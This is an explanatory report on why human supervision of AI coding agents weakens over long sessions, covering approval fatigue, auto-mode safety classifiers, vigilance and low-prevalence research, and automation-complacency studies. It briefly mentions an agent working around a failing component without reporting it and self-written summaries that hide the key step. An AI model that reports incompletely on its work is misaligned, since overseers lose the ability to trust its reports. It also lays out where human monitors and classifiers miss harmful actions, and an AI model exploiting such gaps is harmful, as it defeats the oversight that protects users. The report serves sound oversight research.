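# How human supervision of AI agents weakens over long sessions with few approvals

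## What a person does while an agent works for hours

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it take actions such as running code, editing files, calling other programs and sending messages to other agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses a similar working definition. Unlike a chatbot, which waits after each answer, an agent goes on from one action to the next for minutes or sometimes hours, and some of those actions will be wrong. The overseer is the person responsible for noticing and stopping the wrong ones, usually the same person who set the task. A session is one continuous stretch of the agent's work for that person, and it may include hundreds of actions.

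*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the overseer's job into monitoring and intervention. To monitor, a person must have the relevant cues, notice them, and interpret them correctly. To intervene, the person needs the authority and skill to act, and an action that can still help. Someone who spots a bad command a minute after it has run has monitored well but may be too late to intervene usefully.

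Article 14 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, monitor them, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, override their output and stop them (consolidated text, European Commission's *Article 14* page). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the original start date for these duties. An amendment moved it to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Hallsworth complains in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* that the Act leaves open how long anyone can keep up such oversight.

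### One coding session, from instruction to result

Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls Anthropic counted on its public API, so a coding session is a good example. Suppose a developer at an online store asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move the customer records to a new database layout. The developer adds "don't touch the live database" and expects the job to take about three hours.

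The developer can first intervene before the agent changes any files. According to Anthropic's documentation, an agent in plan mode reads files and runs exploratory commands, then writes a plan, and normally edits nothing until the developer approves it. The developer can send the plan back, rewrite it in a text editor, approve it and review every edit by hand, or approve it and let the agent run under automatic checks. Misunderstandings are easiest to correct at this stage, and the type of approval the developer chooses also affects how often the agent will stop to ask questions later. The agent may still depart from the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

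An approval request, or permission prompt, is a pause in which the agent asks the overseer to allow or refuse one action or plan. In manual mode, Claude Code pauses for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Anthropic conceded in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that these settings kept developers from starting a large task and walking away. A middle setting allows file edits without a prompt, and the developer reads them afterwards.

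In auto mode, a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in the developer's place and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced it as the default for individual and team plans from August 2026, and Anthropic has since extended it to interactive sessions on every plan. Developers can still write rules that require their approval for chosen commands, such as a push to the shared repository. Without such rules, a three-hour session may contain hardly any approval requests unless the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total. The ordinary prompts then return, and the developer who has to answer them may have seen none of the work that led to the blocked actions.

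The instruction about the live database can also be lost during a long session. The classifier rereads the conversation at each check and treats a stated limit as a reason to block. But the software condenses earlier conversation to save space, and the limit can disappear with the message that held it. Supervision then weakens as the session gets longer, even though the user has done nothing wrong. Anthropic advises users to write a deny rule wherever they need a hard guarantee.

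While the agent works, the developer can watch and interrupt. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The next, at 17%, was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Without an approval request to prompt them, developers have to follow the work closely enough to notice when to interrupt, which takes most of the time the agent was supposed to save. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) quotes a software practitioner who said in an interview that it turns a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

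The agent can also stop on its own to ask something. In the same Anthropic sample, 35% of these stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% were to get diagnostic information or test results, and 13% were to clarify a vague request. Only 11% were to get approval before an action. These questions are useful, but they depend on the model detecting its own uncertainty, so they give no protection when it is confidently wrong. Auto mode also encourages the model to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so turning it on reduces both approval prompts and questions from the agent.

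Finally, the developer reviews the finished work by reading the agent's summary, running the tests and going through a diff, a line-by-line comparison of the files before and after. This review can be careful because there is no time pressure, but it is limited by the material available. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a short summary can hide the step that mattered, and that the system that acted may also have written the explanation and validation of its own work. A diff covers only files, so it will not show an email the agent sent in the second hour.

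### What a late check can repair

The developer can leave a mistake for that final review only if someone can still undo it then. Version control can restore a source file that the agent damaged, but customer records that nobody backed up can't be recovered once the agent deletes them.

Anthropic graded harmful actions from real sessions on a severity scale that took reversibility into account. Overwriting a scratch file, which is fully reversible and confined to the user's workspace, scored 0. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The scale combines reversibility with the amount of harm, though an irreversible action can be minor, as a tactless email usually is. Both matter when placing checkpoints (planned points at which the overseer looks at the work), but reversibility decides the timing. The overseer needs to check a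 payment or message before the agent sends it, because a later check, as Shi and DiFranzo put it, "records consent too late".

Irreversible actions appear to be rare. Anthropic estimated that they made up 0.8% of the tool calls on its public interface, based on Claude's classifications. If that rate held within a session of 500 actions, about four would be irreversible, and a person could review those carefully if something reliably picked them out. Auto mode tries to catch some of them. Its classifier's default list of blocked actions includes production deployments, forced overwrites of shared code history and commands that discard unsaved work. It is hard to tell from outside whether other products put their checkpoints in sensible places. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public papers and documents on agents and found that 40 clearly described tool access, 6 the placement of checkpoints,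 and 2 recovery from a wrong action. They measured only what developers and researchers disclose, so better controls may exist undisclosed.

Reversible mistakes also get harder to fix the longer they go unnoticed, though there is more time to catch them. A wrong assumption made in the first ten minutes may take one line to fix right away. After two more hours, the agent may have built 200 actions on it, and the developer has to either untangle them or throw the session away.

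### Too many requests and too few

Supervision of such a session can weaken in two ways. The first happens when the agent asks for approval often. People respond less and less to a prompt they see repeatedly. Psychologists call this habituation, and agent developers speak of approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) illustrates the problem with two guards on the same coding agent, one that sends five actions a day to a human reviewer and one that sends five hundred. The guard that sends five hundred looks safer, but by the three-hundredth routine approval the reviewer is clicking from habit and approves a malicious action far down the queue.

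Supervision can also weaken when the overseer has no prompts to answer and only watches. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long passive monitoring. They become less likely to detect occasional signals the longer they watch, an effect known as the vigilance decrement. The overseer also loses track of what the agent is doing. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to the out-of-the-loop problem, in which someone who has not been following the automation intervenes slowly or poorly. If the web shop's developer comes back after ninety minutes to a question about dropping a table and no longer knows what the table is for, paying full attention may not help much.

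Experiments with people approving agents' actions, and most records of agents in everyday use, cover sessions with many approval prompts, because prompts were what researchers could count. The evidence on sessions with few prompts comes mainly from other fields, in studies of laboratory watch-keeping, of people supervising reliable automation in simulators, and of drivers who must take back the wheel. Those studies are older and more numerous, but their participants were not overseeing software that explains itself in fluent prose. Hallsworth suspects that this fluency weakens supervision further, because it gives the impression that a second supervisor is already on duty.

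The obvious fix for each problem tends to worsen the other. Cutting routine prompts spares the overseer's attention but also removes the regular contact that kept them familiar with the work. Adding prompts to keep a bored overseer engaged gives them more to click through. Hallsworth makes the same point about a wider pair of problems, overload from checking too much and atrophy from checking too little. He argues that they call for almost opposite responses and can affect the same person on the same day.

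Turan's example of two guards covers only the harm from too many requests. The reviewer who sees five requests a day reads each one carefully, and in the accompanying simulation a reviewer starts out perfectly reliable and gets worse only as requests pile up. The model leaves out what a reviewer forgets or never learns between requests, so it supports the claim that five hundred a day is too many but can't show that five is enough.

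*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) judges it impossible for people to approve every action once agents carry out long and complex chains of them. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by risk, reversibility and sensitivity, together with monitoring, batch review and help from other AI systems. This recommendation leaves open how many points there should be and how far apart.

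### Telling poor judgement from a high bar

An overseer who starts to let harmful actions through may have become worse at recognising them, or may still recognise them about as well but want more evidence before objecting. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two causes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people checking AI output, and it fits approval requests well.

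Imagine that every action gives the overseer an impression of how suspicious it looks, as a point on a single scale. Harmless actions scatter around a low average and harmful ones around a higher average, and the two groups overlap. The distance between the averages, in standard deviations, is the person's sensitivity, written *d′*. The criterion, *c*, is the point on the scale above which the person says "bad". A harmful action above the criterion is a hit, and a harmless one above it is a false alarm. If both groups follow a normal curve with the same spread, and *c* counts from the average of the harmless actions, then

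hit rate = 1 − Φ(*c* − *d′*)  and  false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(*c*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *x*. (Many authors count the criterion from the midpoint between the two averages instead.)

An overseer with a sensitivity (*d′*) of 2 and a criterion of 1, halfway between the averages, stops 84% of harmful actions (hits) and 16% of harmless ones (false alarms). If the criterion drifts up to 2.5, perhaps because so many earlier alarms were false, hits drop to 31% and false alarms to 0.6%, even though the person can tell harmful actions from harmless ones as well as before. If *d′* instead falls to 1 and the criterion stays halfway between the averages, hits fall to 69% and false alarms rise to 31%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful.

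| Overseer | *d′* | *c* | Harmful actions stopped, of 10 | Harmless actions stopped, of 990 | Requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 1 | 8.4 | 157 | 83% |
| Wants more evidence | 2 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 6 | 99% |
| Discriminates less well | 1 | 0.5 | 6.9 | 305 | 69% |

The second overseer is not necessarily lazy. If a miss and a needless refusal are equally bad and only one request in a hundred is harmful, the optimal criterion is about 3.3, which is even stricter than this overseer's and catches roughly one harmful action in ten. A criterion of 1 makes sense only if the overseer considers a miss 99 times as bad as a needless refusal. That may be about right for an irreversible deletion, but the overseer has to deal with the 157 needless refusals today and may never experience the deletion.

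The distinction matters for remedies. Researchers have shifted the criterion by changing instructions, rewards and the frequency of bad items (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025, *Beyond detection rate*). Those changes don't help an overseer who has lost track of the work and can no longer tell a harmful command from a harmless one. That person needs better information. The two problems will often occur together, since someone who approves without reading has no evidence to weigh. They can also be hard to separate in data. Skinner and Giesbrecht warn that when false alarms start close to zero, they have no room to fall, so a drop in hits could come from either cause.

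The same arithmetic limits what anyone can infer from approval rates. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve reflexively, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe commands. If three requests in a hundred should be refused, an overseer who refuses exactly those three approves 97%, but so does one who refuses three at random and catches almost none of the bad ones. Anthropic's comparison with plans, of which users reject 39%, is only suggestive, because a plan contains much more to disagree with than a command to run the tests. Telling a careful overseer from a careless one requires knowing which requests were bad. Nobody has a full list in everyday use, so experimenters plant bad requests of their own.

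## Laboratory studies of watching for rare events

During the Second World War, radar operators on British aircraft were missing German submarines. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate why, and how long an operator could usefully stay at the screen. The experiments he published in 1948 started research on the vigilance decrement, and many later studies are variations on them.

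*Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes a task in which participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface like the hand of a clock. The pointer moved the same distance every second, except that it occasionally skipped a step, and participants had to report each skip. There were 12 skips in every 20 minutes, or about one in a hundred movements. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. After the first half hour, participants missed many more skips, and their performance stayed low for the rest of the watch. Those who had the break recovered fully.

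Mackworth also tried to improve performance during the two-hour watch. In one version, participants were waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting made them worse overall, but when a message came after an hour, their detection rose sharply. In another version, they also monitored a display of an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told them to expect more signals then, but this made no difference. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, lists the telephone call, the break and feedback on performance among the things that reduced or removed the decline, and reports that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. However, the telephone message also encouraged people to try harder, so either the interruption or the encouragement could have caused the improvement.

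How quickly attention declines varies with the person and the task, so half an hour is not a natural limit. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, report that most studies find a steep early fall followed by a plateau or a slower decline, but that individuals rarely follow this group-level curve closely. Skinner and Giesbrecht favour a task in which pictures appear one after another, nine out of ten for 800 milliseconds and the rest for 1,120, and people report the longer ones. Detection drops within three minutes. Shalev leaves open whether a decline over minutes and a decline over an hour are the same phenomenon.

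### Sensitivity, criterion, or not looking

The fall in detection could reflect lower sensitivity or a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. In 1963 two pairs of researchers applied signal detection theory to this question and got opposite answers. Broadbent and Gregory concluded that the criterion became stricter while sensitivity held steady. J. Mackworth and Taylor used a clock hand that moved continuously and sometimes paused, and found that sensitivity fell, even in a forced-choice version, where the criterion cannot matter. Klein and Feltmate point out that Broadbent and Gregory's participants did not detect fewer signals as time went on, so there was no decrement to explain. But when Broadbent and Gregory tried again in 1965 with occasional brighter flashes, they still saw "no indication whatever" of a fall in sensitivity.

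Also in 1963, Jerison and Pickett proposed a third possibility, that the observer may stop paying attention to the display. Someone who has looked away, fallen asleep or started to daydream reports nothing, whether or not there is a signal. Klein and Feltmate point out that such lapses are hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

Suppose the overseer from the earlier example, who has a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 1 and stops 84% of harmful actions and 16% of harmless ones, now looks at only half the actions and lets the rest through. If they judge the actions they look at exactly as before, both rates halve, to 42% and 8%. From those rates, the usual formulas give a sensitivity of 1.2 and a criterion of 1.4, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that the overseer had become less discerning and more reluctant to object.

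Part of the disagreement seemed to come from the event rate, which is how often the observer has to judge an event, whether or not it is a signal. By 1971 Broadbent had concluded that a fast stream lowers sensitivity, while with brief signals in a slow stream only the criterion changes. In 1979 Parasuraman narrowed this further, concluding from the literature that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard.

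He tested the idea with sounds, presented 15 or 30 times a minute over three 15-minute blocks. In one task the signal was a tone inside a burst of noise, so everything needed for the judgement was present at once. In the other, every event was a tone and the signal was a slightly louder one, so listeners had to remember how loud the ordinary tone was. Hits and false alarms declined in all conditions, as they would if listeners had become stricter about what they reported as a signal. Sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from other sounds, declined only in the louder-tone task at 30 sounds a minute.

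Parasuraman's rule did not hold up when See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. Sensitivity fell in the great majority, including many that the rule would have exempted. Their evidence is thinnest for the conditions most relevant to supervising agents, in which symbols such as letters or digits appear slowly. Only 39 of the conditions used symbols, and just four of those presented them slowly.

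Thomson and colleagues then argued that many of these declines were artefacts of short, easy tasks, in which people made so few false alarms that a stricter criterion could lower only their hits. They asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals. Some participants also saw a few lures, words for animals without four legs, which produced more false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall when it was computed over all the words, but when it was computed over only the targets and lures, it stayed level and only the criterion changed. Fraulini and colleagues disputed the argument, and Klein and Feltmate agree that it ignores large parts of the literature.

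A newer method varies the strength of the signal and fits a curve to the responses, which lets researchers estimate lapses separately from sensitivity and the criterion. The first study to use it found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. Other researchers then applied it to a large existing dataset that had seemed to show a decline in sensitivity, and found that lapses accounted for the apparent decline. Hemmerich and colleagues report that later studies with this method have found only the criterion and lapses to be robust predictors of the decrement.

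The evidence is strongest for the stricter criterion, followed by lapses. A true loss of sensitivity remains disputed, though Klein and Feltmate think it shouldn't be ruled out in every case. Skinner and Giesbrecht want to settle the matter with tasks that produce more false alarms. Jerison had already objected to this kind of proposal in the 1970s, because observers in real watches make few false alarms and a task that forces them to make more may no longer test sustained attention.

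The right remedy for an overseer's misses depends on whether they come from a strict criterion or a lapse in attention. Highlighting the suspicious part of a command may help an overseer who is looking at it and can't decide, but it won't help one who is reading email.

### Why attention fails

One explanation is that watching uses up a limited mental resource that is slow to refill. If so, harder tasks should produce steeper declines, and longer rests should help more. Hemmerich and colleagues cite several experiments in which more demanding tasks worsened the decline, and others in which sleep loss did. In an early study, response times improved after an interruption, and improved more after a longer one.

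The opposite view is that watching demands too little, so people get bored, respond mindlessly and let their thoughts drift. If so, people should perform worse on easier tasks, and a change of activity should help even if it isn't restful. Evidence supports this view too. People have performed worse on an undemanding watch than on one with a second task added, and they report more off-task thoughts as a watch goes on.

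Studies have supported both predictions about difficulty, partly because "difficulty" covers different things. Making the signal fainter tends to make performance decline faster, while making the signals more varied has improved performance. A moderate level of difficulty may be best. In one experiment that Hemmerich and colleagues cite, performance fell under both low and high mental load and held steady under a moderate one, but a later attempt did not reproduce the pattern. It is therefore uncertain whether giving overseers more to do would keep them alert.

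Almost any theory predicts that breaks help, so the speed of recovery is more informative than the recovery itself. In another early experiment, people watched a clock and also responded to light flashes, and a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline on both tasks. Mackworth's telephone message worked at once. If people had exhausted something that takes a long time to replace, neither the interruptions nor the message should have been so effective.

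Quick recovery fits better with theories in which people still have the capacity to watch but stop applying it. The opportunity-cost account holds that people weigh, mostly unconsciously, the value of continuing to watch against other things they could do or think about. The alternatives become more attractive as the watch continues with little result. The similar resource-control account holds that mind wandering is the default and that the control needed to prevent it weakens over time. On both accounts, rewards should restore performance, and they do, but only briefly. The weakness of the opportunity-cost account is that it can explain either result on difficulty, because a dull task and an exhausting one can both seem less worthwhile than the alternatives.

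If the opportunity-cost account is even partly right, laboratory studies may understate the problem for people supervising agents. Laboratory participants have nothing to do except watch the clock, while a developer supervising an agent has other work waiting on the same screen and usually started the agent to free up time for that work.

People may start a watch expecting more signals than there will be, report too many, and then report fewer as they learn the true rate. This would explain at least part of the shift in criterion without any of the explanations above. Klein and Feltmate describe a reanalysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this idea. But learning the rate can't explain why a break restores detection, because people still know after the break how rare the signals are.

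Hancock makes a more radical objection, that the vigilance decrement arises because laboratory studies force people to keep watch. The objection has some support, since people do better when they control the pace. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that similar declines occur in automated driving and military surveillance. They also cite a study of mammogram reading in which radiologists' sensitivity did not fall with time, which they attribute to the high stakes. Another possible reason is that a mammogram, unlike a step an agent has skipped, stays in front of the reader.

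Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single theory will cover all the findings, and the mixed results on task difficulty support that doubt. It would also be hard to explain everything by daydreaming, since jumping spiders show a similar decline, which caffeine reduces.

### Rarity as a separate cause

The rarity of signals, as well as time on the task, affects how often people miss them. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and looked for one that was slightly larger than the rest. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36% between conditions. People made more hits and more false alarms when targets were more common. Their criterion for reporting a target became stricter as the session went on, especially when targets were rare.

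Those displays were brief. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, points out that radiologists and baggage screeners examine images that stay on the screen until they decide to move on, so a momentary lapse need not make them miss the target. To test whether rarity still matters when images stay visible, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had non-experts search for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent objects that resembled the contents of a suitcase in an X-ray. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did.

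Time on the task can't easily explain this low-prevalence effect. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, reproduced it in a session of about 80 minutes with a break after every 200 displays. Half their participants saw the rare targets first and half saw them last, and the order had no systematic effect.

Wolfe and colleagues originally proposed that people miss rare targets because they give up too early. After a long run of displays without a target, people spend less and less time on each one before answering "absent", until they stop before they would normally have found the target. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, responses just before a miss were about a quarter of a second faster than those just before a hit. Peltier and Becker (*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, 2017) tested 141 students and found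 a strong correlation (0.79) between how long the students searched before answering "absent" and how accurate they were with rare targets.

*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) gives the usual account, that people miss rare targets because they stop searching early and adopt a stricter criterion for saying "present". Eye tracking suggests that this account is incomplete. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reviews studies in which people searching for rare targets looked at fewer objects, but were also slower to recognise a target they had looked at, and more likely to dismiss it. People whom Wolfe's group penalised for answering too fast slowed down but still missed many targets, so making someone spend longer on a display evidently doesn't ensure that they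 use the time to search.

Some misses may come from pressing the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often saw the target just as they pressed the wrong key out of habit, so they let half their participants correct the previous answer. Before corrections, this group missed rare targets about as often as the others did. After corrections, it missed 10% of them, compared with 31% for the others, and rarity no longer made a statistically significant difference. However, the result comes from ten people, and their miss rate still rose from 4% with common targets to 10% with rare ones. According to Peltier and Becker, other researchers have tried the same correction procedure and still found the low-prevalence effect. Key-press errors seem to occur in some tasks, but they don't explain the effect in general.

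*Airport Scanner*, a smartphone game in which players search luggage for banned items, has supplied data on items that appear too rarely to study easily in a laboratory. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* draws on millions of its trials and finds a logarithmic relationship between how often an item appears and how often players detect it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items were different objects from the common ones, so they may also have been harder to recognise. Still, players seem to have adjusted to the frequency of each kind of item and not only to the frequency of banned items as a whole.

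### Trained searchers

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists, who have more at stake than students and game players, during their ordinary work. Over nine months they added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to a hospital's screening queue. This raised the share of cancers in the queue from about 0.3% to about 1%. The 14 participating radiologists had agreed to the study, but none reported recognising an added case. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one sitting of around three hours, knowing it was an experiment.

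In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). In the test session they missed 12% on average, and all six found seven of the cancers that their practice had missed. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic, 20% against 27%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The study compared real work with a laboratory exercise, so the two settings differed in more than how rare cancer was. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic. They could hardly have avoided using two settings, because radiologists would have noticed at once if half their patients had cancer.

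The rates correspond to a sensitivity of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the test session, so a stricter criterion might not be the whole explanation. But with only 50 cancers, the difference in sensitivity could easily be due to chance.

Wolfe reports similar effects in specialists reading cervical smears and in newly trained airport screeners. He suggests that rarity may account for perhaps half the cancers that breast screening misses, but this is a rough inference from one hospital. Attempts to counter the effect have mostly failed or have increased false alarms along with correct detections.

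Two studies found no such effect, and they help show when it appears. In 2003 Gur and colleagues varied the prevalence of disease in a laboratory test of radiologists and found no change in accuracy. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is roughly the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen diseased case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. This area measures sensitivity across all possible criteria, so it does not detect a shift in the criterion. The group's 2008 reanalysis of its data found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence in a way that fits a change of criterion. The two sets of findings are therefore compatible, because readers can rank cases equally well and still act on fewer of them. Fleck and Mitroff add that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, so hasty responses are unlikely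 to explain what they miss.

Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, had ten radiologists and ten novices search lung scans for three kinds of lesion. A harmless air pocket appeared in 40% of images, a nodule that can be an early cancer in 8%, and an obvious cancer in 2%. Novices missed the rarer lesions somewhat more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. Radiologists instead missed the common, harmless lesion most. The researchers attribute this to the radiologists' knowledge of which lesions are serious.

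The task was easy, and half of all images contained some lesion, so participants never saw the long runs of lesion-free images that encourage people to stop searching early. The result still suggests that expertise and a sense of what matters can offset the rarity of one kind of target, at least when people regularly find something. However, players of the smartphone game also regularly found other banned items, and they still missed most of the rarest ones.

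| Study and participants | Frequency of rare and common targets | Missed when rare | Missed when common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, non-experts | 1% and 50% | 30% | 7% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, students and others, no corrections | 2% and 50% | 31% | 10% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 2% and 50% | 10% | 4% |
| Evans and colleagues, radiologists | 1% and 50% | 30% | 12% |
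| Nakashima and colleagues, novices | 2% and 40% | 11.5% | 6.7% |
| Nakashima and colleagues, radiologists | 2% and 40% | 1.5% | 4.3% |

People also differ widely from the average in how well they find rare targets. Peltier and Becker cite an earlier experiment in which three of 40 participants found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. In their own study, five measures together predicted more than half the variation in accuracy: visual working memory, vigilance, control of attention, accuracy with common targets, and introversion. The person who sets an agent's task usually also oversees it, so nobody has selected them on any of these measures.

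### Approval requests and live output

An approval request stays on the screen until someone answers it, so it is more like a mammogram than a skip of Mackworth's pointer. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time when signals stay in view. If that holds for approval requests, reaching the third hour of a session should not by itself make an overseer much worse at judging them. The rarity of harmful requests is the greater concern, because after hundreds of harmless ones an overseer will probably read less of each command before approving it and want stronger evidence before refusing.

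On this view, the number of requests matters less than the share that are harmful. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and a filter removes 900 of the harmless ones. The overseer then sees 100 requests, one in ten of them harmful. In Fleck and Mitroff's group without corrections, people missed 31% of targets when targets appeared in 2% of displays, and 19% when they appeared in 10%. A similar improvement with approval requests would be a strong argument for asking less often, but it would depend on a filter that can identify harmless requests. If the filter instead stopped most of the harmful requests and passed on mainly harmless requests it had wrongly flagged, the overseer would see a smaller share of harmful requests than before.

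Reviewing approval requests may be harder than these searches, because participants knew what a tool looked like, whereas a harmful command can take many forms, each extremely rare. The *Airport Scanner* results suggest that how often each form appears also matters, so an overseer who has learned to stop deletions may still miss the first command that sends customer records to an outside address. Corrections are also less useful, because an overseer who notices a mistake just after pressing "approve" can correct it only if the agent hasn't yet acted or if someone can undo what it did.

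Watching an agent's live output is closer to Mackworth's task. Lines appear at the agent's pace, nearly all of them are harmless, and no one asks the overseer for an answer. The overseer may also have to compare each action with something held in memory, such as an instruction not to touch the live database. Parasuraman found that performance on this kind of comparison was prone to decline when events came fast. The main difference from Mackworth's task is that the overseer can usually scroll back, so a lapse of attention may only delay the discovery of a mistake. That delay may be acceptable if the mistake is reversible.

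Monitoring moving scenes falls somewhere between the two kinds of task, and researchers have studied it less. Paavola and Moore (2025) address it in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, motivated by the work of lifeguards, who must watch for rare events.

Almost all the participants in these experiments could also judge each display without knowing what had come before it, apart from a simple standard such as the usual loudness of a tone. Overseers often need more context. Even an attentive person who comes back to find an agent asking whether to drop a database table can't judge the question without knowing what led to it.

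## Simulator studies of people supervising reliable automation

Pilots, power-station operators and drone crews supervised machines that act on their own long before anyone supervised a coding agent. The engineer Thomas Sheridan called this supervisory control. In his 1992 definition, quoted by Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, a person programs a computer from time to time and continuously receives information from it, while the computer does the sensing and acting itself. A developer who gives an agent a three-hour job fits this description, but is often looking at something else while the information arrives.

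Simulator studies of supervisory control resemble a long agent session with few approvals more closely than Mackworth's clock test does. Participants usually have other work to do, the machine is usually right, and participants may still have to deal with a failure after they notice it.

### The job that automation leaves

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) described the problem that most of these studies address. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, which usually means watching for the machine to go wrong and taking over when it does.

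People are bad at monitoring reliable automation. Bainbridge concluded from Mackworth's work that people can monitor effectively for only about half an hour when little happens. That limit was too definite, but most of her argument doesn't depend on it.

Taking over from automation is difficult because skills fade without use, and so does the ability to recall how a process behaves. The operator also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually run plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been watching and must suddenly act gets no such preparation. They also take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual despite having had little practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely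 need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training people.

She also argues that if a company installs a computer because it decides faster and better than the operator, the operator can't verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. A coding agent creates a similar difficulty when it works around a failing component without mentioning it.

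Bainbridge doubted some of the obvious remedies. Managers often made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but she wrote that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". She preferred to give operators hands-on control for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. She based her argument on other people's studies and on experience of industry. Experimenters tested parts of her argument in the following decade, including the short period of hands-on control.

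### Failures of a system that usually works

Many of those experiments used the same simplified flight simulator, in which a participant keeps a target centred with a joystick, pumps fuel between tanks, and watches four gauges for readings that drift out of range. A computer can take over the gauges. When it detects a bad reading, a red light comes on and the computer corrects the fault within four seconds. When it misses one, the green "OK" light stays on, and the participant has ten seconds to notice and press the right key before the fault disappears.

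Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 people do this in four half-hour sessions. Sixteen readings went wrong every ten minutes. In one group, the computer always caught 14 of the 16 for some people and always caught 9 for others. In the other group, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes.

The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. In every later block, the variable-reliability group caught significantly more of the failures that the computer missed. Their catch rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters turned off the computer's gauge monitoring. The constant-reliability group then improved but still did worse than the variable-reliability group.

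The researchers called this automation complacency, which means checking an automated system too little because it has usually been right. They suggested that people settle early on an opinion of a machine that performs steadily and stop testing it, but keep reassessing one whose performance changes.

It made no significant difference whether the computer with constant reliability missed two or seven faults in ten minutes. This seems to conflict with the low-prevalence effect, but if the groups were of equal size, each had only six people, too few to detect a moderate effect. Even the more reliable computer missed a fault every five minutes on average, so neither condition tested rare failures.

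Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the finding in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), based on 40 people across two experiments. The gap in failure detection between constant and variable reliability became substantial after about 20 minutes. But when monitoring the gauges was the participants' only job, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the computer was. Steady reliability evidently made people miss failures only when they also had other tasks to do.

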